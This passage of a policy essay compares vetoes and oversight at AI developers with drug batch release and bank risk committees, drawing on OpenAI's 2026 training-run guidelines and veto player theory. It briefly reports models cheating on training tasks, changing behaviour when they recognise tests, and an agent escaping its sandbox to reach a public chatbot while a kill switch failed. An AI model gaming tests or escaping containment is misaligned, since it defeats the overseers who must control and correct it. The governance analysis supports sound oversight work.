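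Reviewers may also become less careful when they know others can block the same project. In Kretschmer and Jaspersen's version of the model, a reviewer sees a noisy signal of a project's quality and approves the project if the signal is above a cutoff. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues can also block an AI model might reasonably lower the cutoff and leave borderline cases to them. If all three do this, the company still waits for three reviews but gets much less protection from them.

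### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI proposed a multiple veto of this kind on 28 September 2026 in its guidelines for frontier RL runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps in detail.

Before starting or continuing a run, the training team writes a safety case about how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. For training, the team uses AI agents to find and repair tasks where the model could score highly by cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them. For containment, staff keep attacking their own sandbox (the restricted environment the model runs in) to find weaknesses, and they store records of what the agents do that nobody can alter. Monitoring should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff should answer priority alerts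 within a set time.

Someone else then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The dissent report is probably the most useful step for making the reviewers' errors less alike, because the people who decide no longer depend on a single account of the evidence. How useful it is depends on whether the dissenter can look at the raw records or only at the safety case.

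The safety case next goes to several senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. The SSC and other internal oversight bodies also get access to it, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

A training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company should also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went, for example into another model's training data or grading.

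Executives hold the vetoes in this process, so the vetoes are not binding in the sense used here if the chief executive can dismiss them. The research leader also has a conflict of interest, because research leaders are responsible for the run under review. OpenAI wants these leaders' performance reviews to include responsibility for the safety case and any incident response. That would give them a reason to be careful, although the same reviews presumably also reward finishing models on time. The SSC can read the safety case, but no step requires a run to wait for the committee's approval, whatever separate legal powers it has.

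It is also unclear what happens if one of the senior leaders never replies. The run must wait if it needs approval from each of them, but if each only has the power to block it, a leader who is travelling or hasn't finished reading counts as agreeing.

The automatic pause, which takes effect only if nobody acknowledges an alert, would not have helped in the escape that led to the September training pause, because people did respond. On 20 September, an agent in a search-training task reached a public chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the run only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. If the switch had worked, a better rule would have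 been to keep the run paused until someone had established that it was safe to continue.

OpenAI has put some of this into practice. In September it said that it had begun introducing the measures internally, expected to change them over the following weeks, and was still writing a framework to codify them. Training resumed on 1 October, three days after publication, and it is unclear whether that restart went through the whole procedure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that by 18 November research jobs stopped automatically when monitoring found that a model had reached the internet, and that staff could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. Less public evidence exists about the vetoes, and no leader is publicly known to have used one.

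David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company around the time it published the guidelines. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he blamed the culture, not a missing rule, and especially a rush from launch to launch that left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's criticism is a reason to doubt that a leader under that pressure would use a veto often, though it is one person's account and he gave it too early to judge the new procedure.

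### How drug makers approve each batch

Drug manufacturers have used required approval internally for decades. In the US, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (21 CFR 211.22) requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject its products. Its authority also covers ingredients, packaging, labels, half-finished material and products that another company makes under contract. In the EU, Directive 2001/83/EC requires a Qualified Person, an expert with specified training and experience, to certify each batch before the manufacturer can sell it.

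The people who approve the batches work for the manufacturer or under contract to it, so the system cannot rely on their independence from the company. Much of its strength comes from the law. An American company that breaks the manufacturing rules is selling what the law calls adulterated drugs, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. A chief executive could replace the head of quality, but would still need the quality unit's approval and would leave records for inspectors to find.

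The quality unit can also form its own judgment. It must have access to adequate laboratories, and it can review production records to check that staff have fully investigated any errors. It approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, so production staff cannot relax a standard on their own when a batch fails. OpenAI's chief executive, by comparison, can change the company's thresholds unless the board objects.

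Batch release is manageable, though, because the hardest question has already been settled. Regulators have normally reviewed clinical trials and approved a new prescription drug before routine sales begin. The quality unit then has to establish, mostly by measurement, that each batch matches the specification. A new AI model has no approved original to match, and its developers want it to do things that earlier models could not. Rejecting a frontier model could also disrupt most of a company's plans for the year, whereas rejecting one batch among hundreds is a routine expense. And unlike tablets sitting in a warehouse, a model may be running code on the company's computers long before anyone asks to release it.

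A developer could still copy the narrower job of checking that work matches an approved specification. Before each run or test, a quality unit could confirm that the monitors are on, that the sandbox is configured as it was when staff tested it, and that the model is the version described in the safety case. The unit would not have to judge whether the model is safe. Such a check would have stopped the July evaluations at OpenAI if the written procedure had required the usual monitors.

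## What an added veto costs: veto player theory

The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's models all want good projects but sometimes misjudge which projects are good. In a real company, a chief executive, a board and a safety committee may agree on every fact about an AI model and still disagree about releasing it, because they would accept different amounts of risk. An added veto then makes changes harder, including ones that would make the company safer, even if nobody makes a mistake.

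The best-known theory of how vetoes affect change comes from political science. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) compared governments by how easily they can change policy. He defined a veto player as any person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. A new law in Greece needs only parliament's approval, while one in the United States needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the president's veto. He argued that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, their views are further apart, and the members of each are more united.

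Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) builds a general theory around the "winset" of the status quo, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to things as they are. If the winset is small, only small changes can pass, and if it is empty, nothing can change.

### Three players on a line of risk

Suppose a company can choose how much risk to accept from its models, on a scale that starts at 0, where it releases nothing. The chief executive's ideal level is 10, the board's is 6 and the safety committee's is 2. Each prefers levels closer to their own ideal. At first only the chief executive and the board must agree to a change, and then the company requires the committee's approval too.

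If the status quo is 0, the chief executive would accept anything up to 20 and the board anything up to 12, so without the committee they can agree on any level from 0 to 12. The committee would accept nothing above 4, so its veto narrows the range to 0 to 4.

| Current risk | Acceptable range without the committee | Acceptable range with the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 4 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | None |
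| 9 | None | None |
| 12 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 |

The current risk level can't change when it lies between the players' lowest and highest ideal points, because any change would make at least one player worse off. That range runs from 6 to 10 without the committee and from 2 to 10 with it. If the current level is 12, the committee's veto makes no difference, since even the chief executive wants less risk.

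The result also depends on who writes the proposal. Starting from 0, a chief executive who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets 10 without the committee and just under 4 with it. If the committee makes the offer instead, it gets 2. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls the power to make the proposal agenda control, and argues that it gives the US Congress more influence over legislation than the president has. In most companies management writes the proposals, so a committee that can only say yes or no should expect risk near the top of what it would tolerate. A right to draft the conditions of a release would help the committee get closer to 2.

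Some vetoes add no constraint. If the company had appointed a committee with an ideal of 7, that committee would accept anything up to 14 when starting from 0, so the range would stay at 0 to 12. Tsebelis proves that a player whose ideal lies between those of other veto players never narrows the range, and calls such a player "absorbed". On a line, if both outer players prefer a new outcome to the status quo, their ideals lie on the new outcome's side of the midpoint between the two outcomes. Every ideal between theirs lies on that side too, so those players also prefer the new outcome. A company can therefore give a safety committee a full legal veto that changes nothing, by choosing members who are more cautious than the chief executive but less cautious than the board. With the committee at 2, the board is the absorbed player and its veto is redundant.

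The committee's voting rule also affects which changes it will accept. If the status quo is 0 and the three members have ideals of 1, 2 and 6, a majority would accept anything up to 4. If all three have to agree, the limit falls to 2.

### Why a committee also needs a power of recall

An awkward result of the example is that the committee cannot use its veto to withdraw a model already in use. If the current level of risk is 5, the committee can stop the chief executive and the board from raising it to 7, but it cannot lower it to 2 without their agreement, because withdrawing a model is also a change.

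The committee can end up in this position without having approved anything it disliked. It might accept a model with a risk of 3, and users might then find ways to get much more out of it, so that the real risk is 9. The board would now also like less risk, but if the chief executive has to agree, the model stays as it is. Tsebelis finds an early version of the problem in Livy's history of Rome, where the tribunes of the plebs came to be despised because they could only veto, while the other party held executive power.

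A safety committee therefore needs a separate power to order a recall, which could mean withdrawing a model from customers, cutting off staff access or stopping a training run. If the committee can use this power alone, it could lower the risk from 5 to 2 and then veto any increase, so the company would always end up at the committee's ideal.

A milder version would let the committee propose a recall and the board confirm it, without the chief executive's agreement. At a risk of 9, the board would accept any reduction to a level above 3, so the committee could get most of what it wanted. At 5, the board would refuse because it prefers slightly more risk. The committee could also be allowed to suspend the model until the board votes, to protect users. None of these powers helps once a company has published a model's weights.

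### Evidence from governments

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on laws and government decrees about working time and working conditions in Western Europe. For most purposes, he counted each governing party as a veto player. Countries with one or a few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many, particularly when those many players were far apart ideologically. The relationship was stronger for coalitions that had no more parties than they needed for a majority.

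Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but few of them were significant. If companies behave similarly, a developer with a strict committee might make many small upgrades instead of a few large releases. The committee would then have more to review, and each item would look less important.

This is decent evidence, but it covers one area of law in one region and depends on someone's judgment of which laws are significant. Partly to avoid that judgment, later researchers have more often studied spending and taxes. In his own work on budgets, Tsebelis expected governments with many veto players to keep whatever deficits they were used to, which fits both Italy, where deficits stayed high, and Switzerland, where they stayed low. He disagreed with economists who expected such governments to run larger deficits because each player demands a share of the money. By Tsebelis's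 reasoning, a new veto at an AI developer would tend to preserve careless practices as well as careful ones.

Until 1987, the European Union's Council of Ministers in practice made decisions unanimously, so each national government had a veto. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, and the EU passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years. The change in voting rules probably helped, but governments willing to give up their vetoes presumably already wanted many of those laws.

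Evidence from the United States also counts against the theory. David Mayhew found in 1991 that the country passed about as many significant laws when the two parties split control of Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replies that 40 senators can block almost any important bill by filibuster, so major laws need support from both parties in either case. That seems right, but it shows how much the theory's predictions depend on counting the veto players correctly. Counting them is even harder in a company, where an investor who can withhold the next round of funding, or a chief scientist whose department would follow them out, may be a veto player even if no company rule gives them a veto.

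### From parliaments to companies

A board can dismiss the chief executive and can usually dissolve its own committees, whereas an American president cannot dismiss the Senate. The safety committee is therefore a veto player only as long as the others leave it in place. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, study 21 advanced democracies between 1955 and 2015 to see when a veto institution can be influential without coming under serious pressure for reform. They argue that institutions with equal formal powers restrict governments to very different degrees. A company's board can often rewrite a committee's powers at a single meeting, so a committee that refused frequently would probably face serious pressure for reform sooner than a parliament's upper house would.

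The example on the line also assumes that each player's ideal is fixed. But much of the disagreement over an AI model is about how dangerous it is, and a good test result could quickly move the committee's ideal from 2 to 5. Better evidence can therefore make a decision possible where the theory would predict deadlock.

Tsebelis notes that "default outcome", meaning whatever happens if the players fail to agree, would be a more exact term than "status quo". When a committee refuses a release, the default may be that staff keep using the model internally and training its successor. In that case, the committee may have compared the release with a safe alternative that does not exist.

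### Delay, safety fixes and bargaining

Delay is the most obvious drawback of a veto for an AI developer, but the direct expense can be small. Fortune reported expert estimates that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI took in that much in roughly one to five hours in the second quarter of 2026. Lost time could be far more expensive. 刘 reported that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and that some shareholders were disappointed the company had not done more to catch up with Anthropic.

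The August pause does not seem to have done much immediate commercial damage. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause affected later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by September, demand for Astra had left OpenAI with so little spare computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A delay of several months to the company's main model could cost much more than a two-week one.

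An expiry date on refusals would limit the delay. A refusal might last 60 days, after which the committee would have to vote again on whatever evidence management had gathered. The model would stay unreleased until that vote. Even a temporary power to refuse can be strong when time is valuable. Britain's House of Lords can only delay most bills, but Tsebelis cites his research with Jeannette Money showing that it has blocked some by delaying them until an election.

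A veto can also block safety work. The research that OpenAI put on hold after the Hugging Face incident apparently included safety and alignment work, since OpenAI wrote in August that it was moving such work to more secure systems first. Requiring approval for every new version of a model creates a similar problem. Suppose staff discover that a model in use gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and they quickly train a safer version. If the committee cannot meet for ten days, customers keep the dangerous version until then.

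A fast track would solve most of this. Staff could withdraw a model, tighten its filters or restore an earlier approved version without asking, and tell the committee afterwards. Retraining is harder to fast-track because it can add abilities while fixing a fault. The committee could let the risk officer approve a retrained version within a day if it scored no higher than the old one on tests for dangerous capabilities. Without a condition like that, management would have an incentive to describe ordinary upgrades as safety fixes.

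A director who can block a valuable launch can also bargain over it. The director might agree to a release in return for a larger safety budget, which could be a good outcome, or for something unrelated to safety. Tsebelis leaves such trades out of the theory because almost any outcome becomes possible once players can exchange favors for each other's agreement. A company can make these trades harder by requiring written reasons for each refusal, based on evidence about the model, and by letting the full board see what changed before the committee reversed a refusal.

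Responsibility also becomes less clear. If a model causes harm after three parties have approved it, the chief executive can blame the committee for approving it, and the committee can blame management's evidence. Tsebelis expects judges and civil servants to gain power when veto players cannot agree on new laws, because nobody can easily overrule how they interpret the old ones. Their equivalents in a deadlocked AI company are the staff who decide whether an outdated rule covers a new training run. Naming one person who answers for each decision and recording how every director voted would help clarify responsibility, but would not update the rule.

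### When rivals carry on

The most serious objection to a veto at a single developer is that it cannot stop other developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everybody may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any developer that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors.

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or push ahead. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both push ahead, each gets 1. If only one pushes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Pushing ahead is better for each company whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A committee that forces its own company to wait while the rival pushes ahead lowers that company's payoff from 1 to 0.

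Many people inside the industry accept this reasoning. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios also reported fears that if American companies slowed down, China would take the lead, as its developers of open-weight models were catching up.

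Competition can also loosen the rules that a committee applies. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would make any such adjustment cautiously, but under that rule another company's decision could still lower the standard a committee applies.

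How much the objection matters depends on whose model would cause the harm. If a rival is about to release a model with the same hacking abilities, a company that withholds its own may only delay the danger by a few weeks. But stopping OpenAI's July evaluations would have prevented an accident, the Hugging Face break-in, regardless of what other companies were doing. Holding back can also reduce the total risk when a rival goes ahead. If two releases each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster, cancelling one cuts the combined chance from about 2% to 1%.

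Common rules could remove much of the disadvantage of waiting. In the example with two developers, a penalty of more than 1 for pushing ahead makes waiting the better choice for each, whatever the other does. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be more than 2.

OpenAI has moved towards this idea, at least in public. Siddiqui reported that Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer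 would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is essentially pretraining loss on a different scale. Like pretraining loss, it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, although OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. With a shared threshold of this kind, every developer's committee could know when to demand a safety case. A committee that then blocked its company from continuing would not give rivals a lead, as long as those rivals faced equally strict reviews.

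As Constantin points out, however, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In the two-developer example, that amounts to a penalty of zero. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because requiring proof of safeguards would be a real constraint if somebody independent judged the proof. But until developers agree on a limit and on who checks it, a committee that enforced the proposal would still make its company wait alone.

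## Bank risk committees and chief risk officers since 2008

Regulators in the United States and the European Union require large banks to have a risk committee of directors and a chief risk officer (CRO) or equivalent. Banks compete as hard as AI developers do, but because of these rules, a large bank that gives its risk managers real authority can at least expect its rivals to have risk managers too.

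Most of these rules followed the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) reports that before the crisis the vast majority of banks had no chief risk officer. They had a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. Most very large banks did have a risk committee, but a survey of 20 of them found that most of these committees met very infrequently. In 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors, suggested that firms with stronger risk management had done better in the early months of the crisis (cited in Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*).

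Having a chief risk officer and risk limits was not enough at Lehman Brothers. Its bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, found in 2010 that management had exceeded or raised the limits and left some of the firm's riskiest investments out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis.

### What the rules require

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY applies to bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks. Section 252.22 covers those with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and section 252.33 covers larger ones. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires a committee of directors that meets at least quarterly, keeps records of its decisions and has at least one member with experience managing risk at a large firm. The committee approves the company's risk-management policies and reviews regular reports from the chief risk officer (CRO). Under provisions last amended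 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) and unchanged as of February 2026, the CRO reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The CRO's pay must also be consistent with assessing risk objectively.

Congress set the threshold for a risk committee at $10 billion in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and raised it to $50 billion in 2018. The headings in *12 CFR Part 252* still had the $50 billion figure in August 2026.

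The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, goes further. Under its "heightened standards" guidelines (OCC, 2014), the board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk executive's pay and any decision to appoint or remove that person. Risk staff who disagree with the chief executive about a significant risk should tell the directors. Directors should oppose management plans that would exceed the level of risk the board has approved.

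In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for banks covered by these standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) reports that the number of covered banks is expected to fall from 38 to 8. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The OCC also asked whether to exempt banks that are well capitalized and well managed.

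The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards that national regulators write into their own rules. Under its 2015 governance principles, a CRO should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue, and a bank that removes its CRO should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

In the EU, Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires significant banks to have a risk committee of non-executive directors, which advises the board. A bank may not remove its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role, which broadly means the non-executives. The European Banking Authority (EBA) adds detailed guidelines, and it consulted on a new version until 7 November 2025 (*The EBA consults on revised Guidelines on internal governance*, 2025). The draft dropped the word "independent" from one passage about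 control functions, and GBIC (2025), which represents German banks, called the deletion unnecessary. Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann (2026) describe a February 2026 consultation on how banks judge whether directors and holders of key functions are suitable for their posts.

| Rule | Who must approve the CRO's removal | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation YY | Not specified | CRO provisions last amended in 2019 |
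| OCC heightened standards | Board or risk committee | December 2025 proposal to cover 8 banks, down from 38 |
| Basel principles | Board or risk committee | Revised Core Principles of 2024 keep the rule on removal |
| EU directive, Article 76 | Board in its supervisory role | Amendments due to apply from January 2026 cover compliance and audit heads too |
| EBA guidelines | Follow the directive | Consultation on a new version in 2025 |

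The gap in Regulation YY matters because the OCC's proposal would exempt about 30 banks from the American rule that stops a chief executive from unilaterally dismissing the CRO. Their boards could still keep the protection voluntarily.

### Approving policies and limits

None of these rules gives a risk committee a general veto over a bank's deals. The committee mostly approves policies, sets or reviews limits, and checks whether management keeps to them. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (2021), Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found that risk committees' charters confine them to oversight. Huntington Bancshares' charter calls this the committee's "sole and exclusive function". One committee chair told the researchers that "our job is not to actually manage any of the risks". Asked how hard it was to avoid straying into management, chairs gave an average answer of 1.5 on a scale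 from 1 to 5.

A limit can still stop a deal. If a trading desk may hold at most $2 billion of one country's bonds, its traders can buy and sell freely below that figure but need approval from someone more senior to go above it. The limit therefore works as a required approval for unusually large positions only. It saves the committee from reviewing thousands of trades, but whoever can raise the limit can also let the deal through, a weakness that OpenAI's capability thresholds share.

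Under the EBA's 2021 guidelines, a bank may choose to let its chief risk officer (CRO) veto decisions made below the board, such as a loan, an investment or the setting of a limit. If it does, it should write down what the veto covers, how someone can appeal and how the board is involved. The CRO can challenge the board's own decisions and should have any objections recorded, but cannot block them.

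To have a binding veto, a risk officer needs both the power to veto and protection from dismissal. Bank rules protect the officer's job but don't require the bank to grant a veto. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs give several executives a veto but don't protect them from dismissal.

### What keeps a CRO independent

A chief risk officer (CRO) who reports only to the chief executive depends on one person for pay, promotion and access to the board. A second reporting line, to the board, lets directors hear about a problem before the chief executive has decided how to present it. This works only if directors talk to the CRO between meetings and know enough to ask good questions.

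Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 20 risk committees at American financial institutions in 2017, for an average of more than two hours each. All 19 who answered a question about their main contact said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer. Some also met more junior risk staff to see whether they gave the same answers. One chair said that a report could be reassuringly green from top to bottom, and that it was important to understand the people who had put it together.

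None of the 20 chairs described a chief executive obstructing these conversations. But the researchers found about half of the chairs through personal contacts, and a chair in conflict with management would probably be less willing to give an interview. Only one of the chairs had ever been a chief risk officer.

Control over the CRO's hiring, pay and dismissal gives the second reporting line some force. At Bank of America, the risk committee approves the CRO's appointment and removal and reviews the CRO's independence every year. Huntington's committee also approves the CRO's pay. These powers protect a CRO from being fired for an unwelcome report, but a chief executive can still ignore the CRO or cut the risk department's staff until it can check little. The Basel principles therefore say that the board or its risk committee should also approve the CRO's budget.

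The last support comes from outside supervisors, who read confidential files, question the CRO and the committee, and can order a bank to fix what they find. Each of the largest American banks has some supervisors who work on it alone all year. Many of the chairs Stulz and colleagues interviewed dealt directly with supervisors, and their committees spent much of their time on regulatory matters. A CRO can therefore tell the chief executive that supervisors will find a weak control anyway.

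American supervisors have reduced some of this pressure. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve finalized a change to its ratings that allows a large bank with a deficiency in one area, such as governance, to still count as well managed.

### MF Global, HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

MF Global was a futures broker, so the bank rules did not apply to it, but it had a CRO, Michael Roseman, and limits that only the board could raise. After Jon Corzine became chief executive in March 2010, the firm bought large amounts of southern European and Irish government bonds with borrowed money. It would profit if the governments repaid, but lenders could demand more collateral in the meantime, and Roseman warned about this. Corzine asked the board for higher limits, and it approved them.

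In January 2011 Corzine replaced Roseman with Michael Stockman, who reported to the chief operating officer. The bond position kept growing, to about $6.3 billion. When MF Global went bankrupt on 31 October 2011, roughly $1.6 billion of customers' money was missing. The oversight subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee gave this account in a November 2012 staff report and blamed Corzine for the collapse. It is less clear how far the argument over the bonds caused Roseman's departure. A rule on dismissal might have kept him in his job, but it would not have stopped the bond purchases, because the directors had heard his concerns and sided with Corzine.

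Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board about a sales culture that was outpacing the bank's controls. He also said that his successor came from sales and had no background in risk management. HBOS rejected his account, and the accounting firm KPMG, which investigated for the bank, did not support his claims. The losses that brought HBOS down came mainly from corporate lending, whereas Moore had been worried about retail sales.

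The better evidence about HBOS concerns its whole risk function, which the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2013 called a cardinal weakness of the bank. The commission found that successive risk directors lacked experience in risk, had less influence than the heads of the business divisions, and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A risk officer in that position may go easy on a future boss even without a threat of dismissal.

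Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Laura Izurieta gave up the role in April, and the bank hired her successor, Kim Olson, at the end of December. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and held long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. It failed on 10 March 2023.

The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that SVB had been breaching its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017, so the vacancy alone does not explain the failure. In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank had not sold any bonds to reduce it. The directors did not hold management to account, although the risk committee met 18 times in 2022, compared with seven the year before.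 The Federal Reserve's supervisors were also slow to force a correction.

### Whether stronger risk functions make banks safer

Failures are easier to find than cases in which a CRO saved a bank, because failures prompt official reports. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure the general effect by scoring the risk functions of 72 listed American bank holding companies for every year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

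Their index combines six measures:

- whether the company had a CRO or an equivalent
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

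"Tail risk" is the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days a year. It averaged 4.7% over the whole period. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. That is an average fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. Companies with a high index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it, and each additional standard deviation in the index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008.

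The link between a strong risk function and lower tail risk may not be causal, because a cautious bank may both respect its CRO and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this partly by comparing each bank with itself over time. They also used the Russian financial crisis of 1998, after which many banks strengthened their controls. They predicted the strength of each bank's risk function from how much other banks of similar size had improved theirs, and the link with lower tail risk remained. This test assumes that the improvements at similar banks affected a bank's later risk only through its own risk function, which is hard to verify because banks of similar size often share lines of business.

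The results do not show which part of the index mattered most. In comparisons of the same bank over time, neither the CRO's relative pay nor the quality of the committee's oversight had a clear link to tail risk on its own. The index does not measure whether a CRO could refuse a deal.

Aebi and colleagues studied 372 American banks and found that having a CRO on the executive board made no clear difference to shareholders' returns between July 2007 and December 2008. For 85 mostly larger banks, they also knew whom the CRO reported to. Compared with otherwise similar banks, those whose CRO reported to the board kept about 24 cents more of each dollar of share value, and those whose CRO reported to the chief executive kept about 28 cents less. These differences are large, but only seven banks were in the first group and six in the second, so a few unusual banks could account for them. The researchers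 had no good way to test for cause and effect, and they warn that a stronger CRO might reduce returns in normal years.

In the same study, having a risk committee was associated with a return about 31 percentage points lower, and each additional meeting a year with a return about 5 points higher. Taken literally, these estimates mean the overall association was positive only for committees that met at least seven times a year, and the average was about four. SVB failed even though its risk committee met 18 times in a year, so frequent meetings do not guarantee good results.

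The Dodd-Frank Act provided a better experiment, because it forced some banks to create risk committees and appoint CROs. Balasubramanyan and three co-authors compared these banks with banks that already had a committee or CRO, and with banks just below the size threshold. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes their 120 statistical tests, which used five measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of the tests, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the rest. At the conventional 5% level, chance alone would produce a significant fall about 2.5% of the time. The researchers had too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to make the second comparison for CROs, so the evidence on committees is stronger.

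Stulz and colleagues likewise found that banks did not become less risky after adding a risk committee, and that banks with committees were no safer during the crisis. They argue that this is to be expected when a board serves shareholders, because such a board wants the bank to take the most profitable amount of risk. A good committee will therefore sometimes tell overcautious managers to take more risk.

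These findings are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a CRO or an equivalent, so the differences between banks came from the officer's standing and the committee's quality. A bank that creates a committee because the law requires it may still have a weak committee and a CRO with little standing. An AI developer that creates a committee under pressure probably shouldn't expect much from it. A committee that answers to shareholders may also accept more risk than the public would.

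A chief risk officer (CRO) might even increase a bank's risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell et al., 2017) studied 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010 and argues that CROs encouraged the growth of new and complex derivatives. Many CROs wanted to maximize returns for a given amount of risk, and the derivatives seemed to offer that. Other executives may also have felt free to take more risk once somebody else was in charge of controlling it. The CROs mostly seem to have believed in what they were doing, so the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, went too far in comparing the result to appointing a pyromaniac as fire warden. A head of safety at an AI developer could also increase risk if researchers came to assume that any training run the safety team had not stopped must be safe.

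A high score does not guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses. JPMorgan's risk function ranked fifth of the 72 in Ellul and Yerramilli's index just before the crisis. In 2012 the bank's London traders lost about $6 billion, although it had both a risk committee and a CRO (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the traders' unit had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. Early in that period the bank had adopted a new model that cut the unit's measured risk roughly in half.

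### What an AI developer could copy

A developer's board could adopt most of the protections for a chief risk officer at its next meeting. It could require the committee's approval to appoint, pay or dismiss the company's senior safety officer (at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer), and promise to announce any removal. It could require the officer to report every serious disagreement with the chief executive to the committee in writing. It should also add the veto that the European Banking Authority leaves optional, with a written scope and an appeal process.

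The SVB case suggests that companies need a rule for when the risk officer's post is vacant. If the officer's power is to block work, nobody could use it during a vacancy. If work needs the officer's approval, a vacancy would halt it and tempt management to press for a quick and agreeable appointment. The committee could make the officer's decisions while the post is empty, and after 60 days the company could be barred from starting its largest training runs until the committee had filled it.

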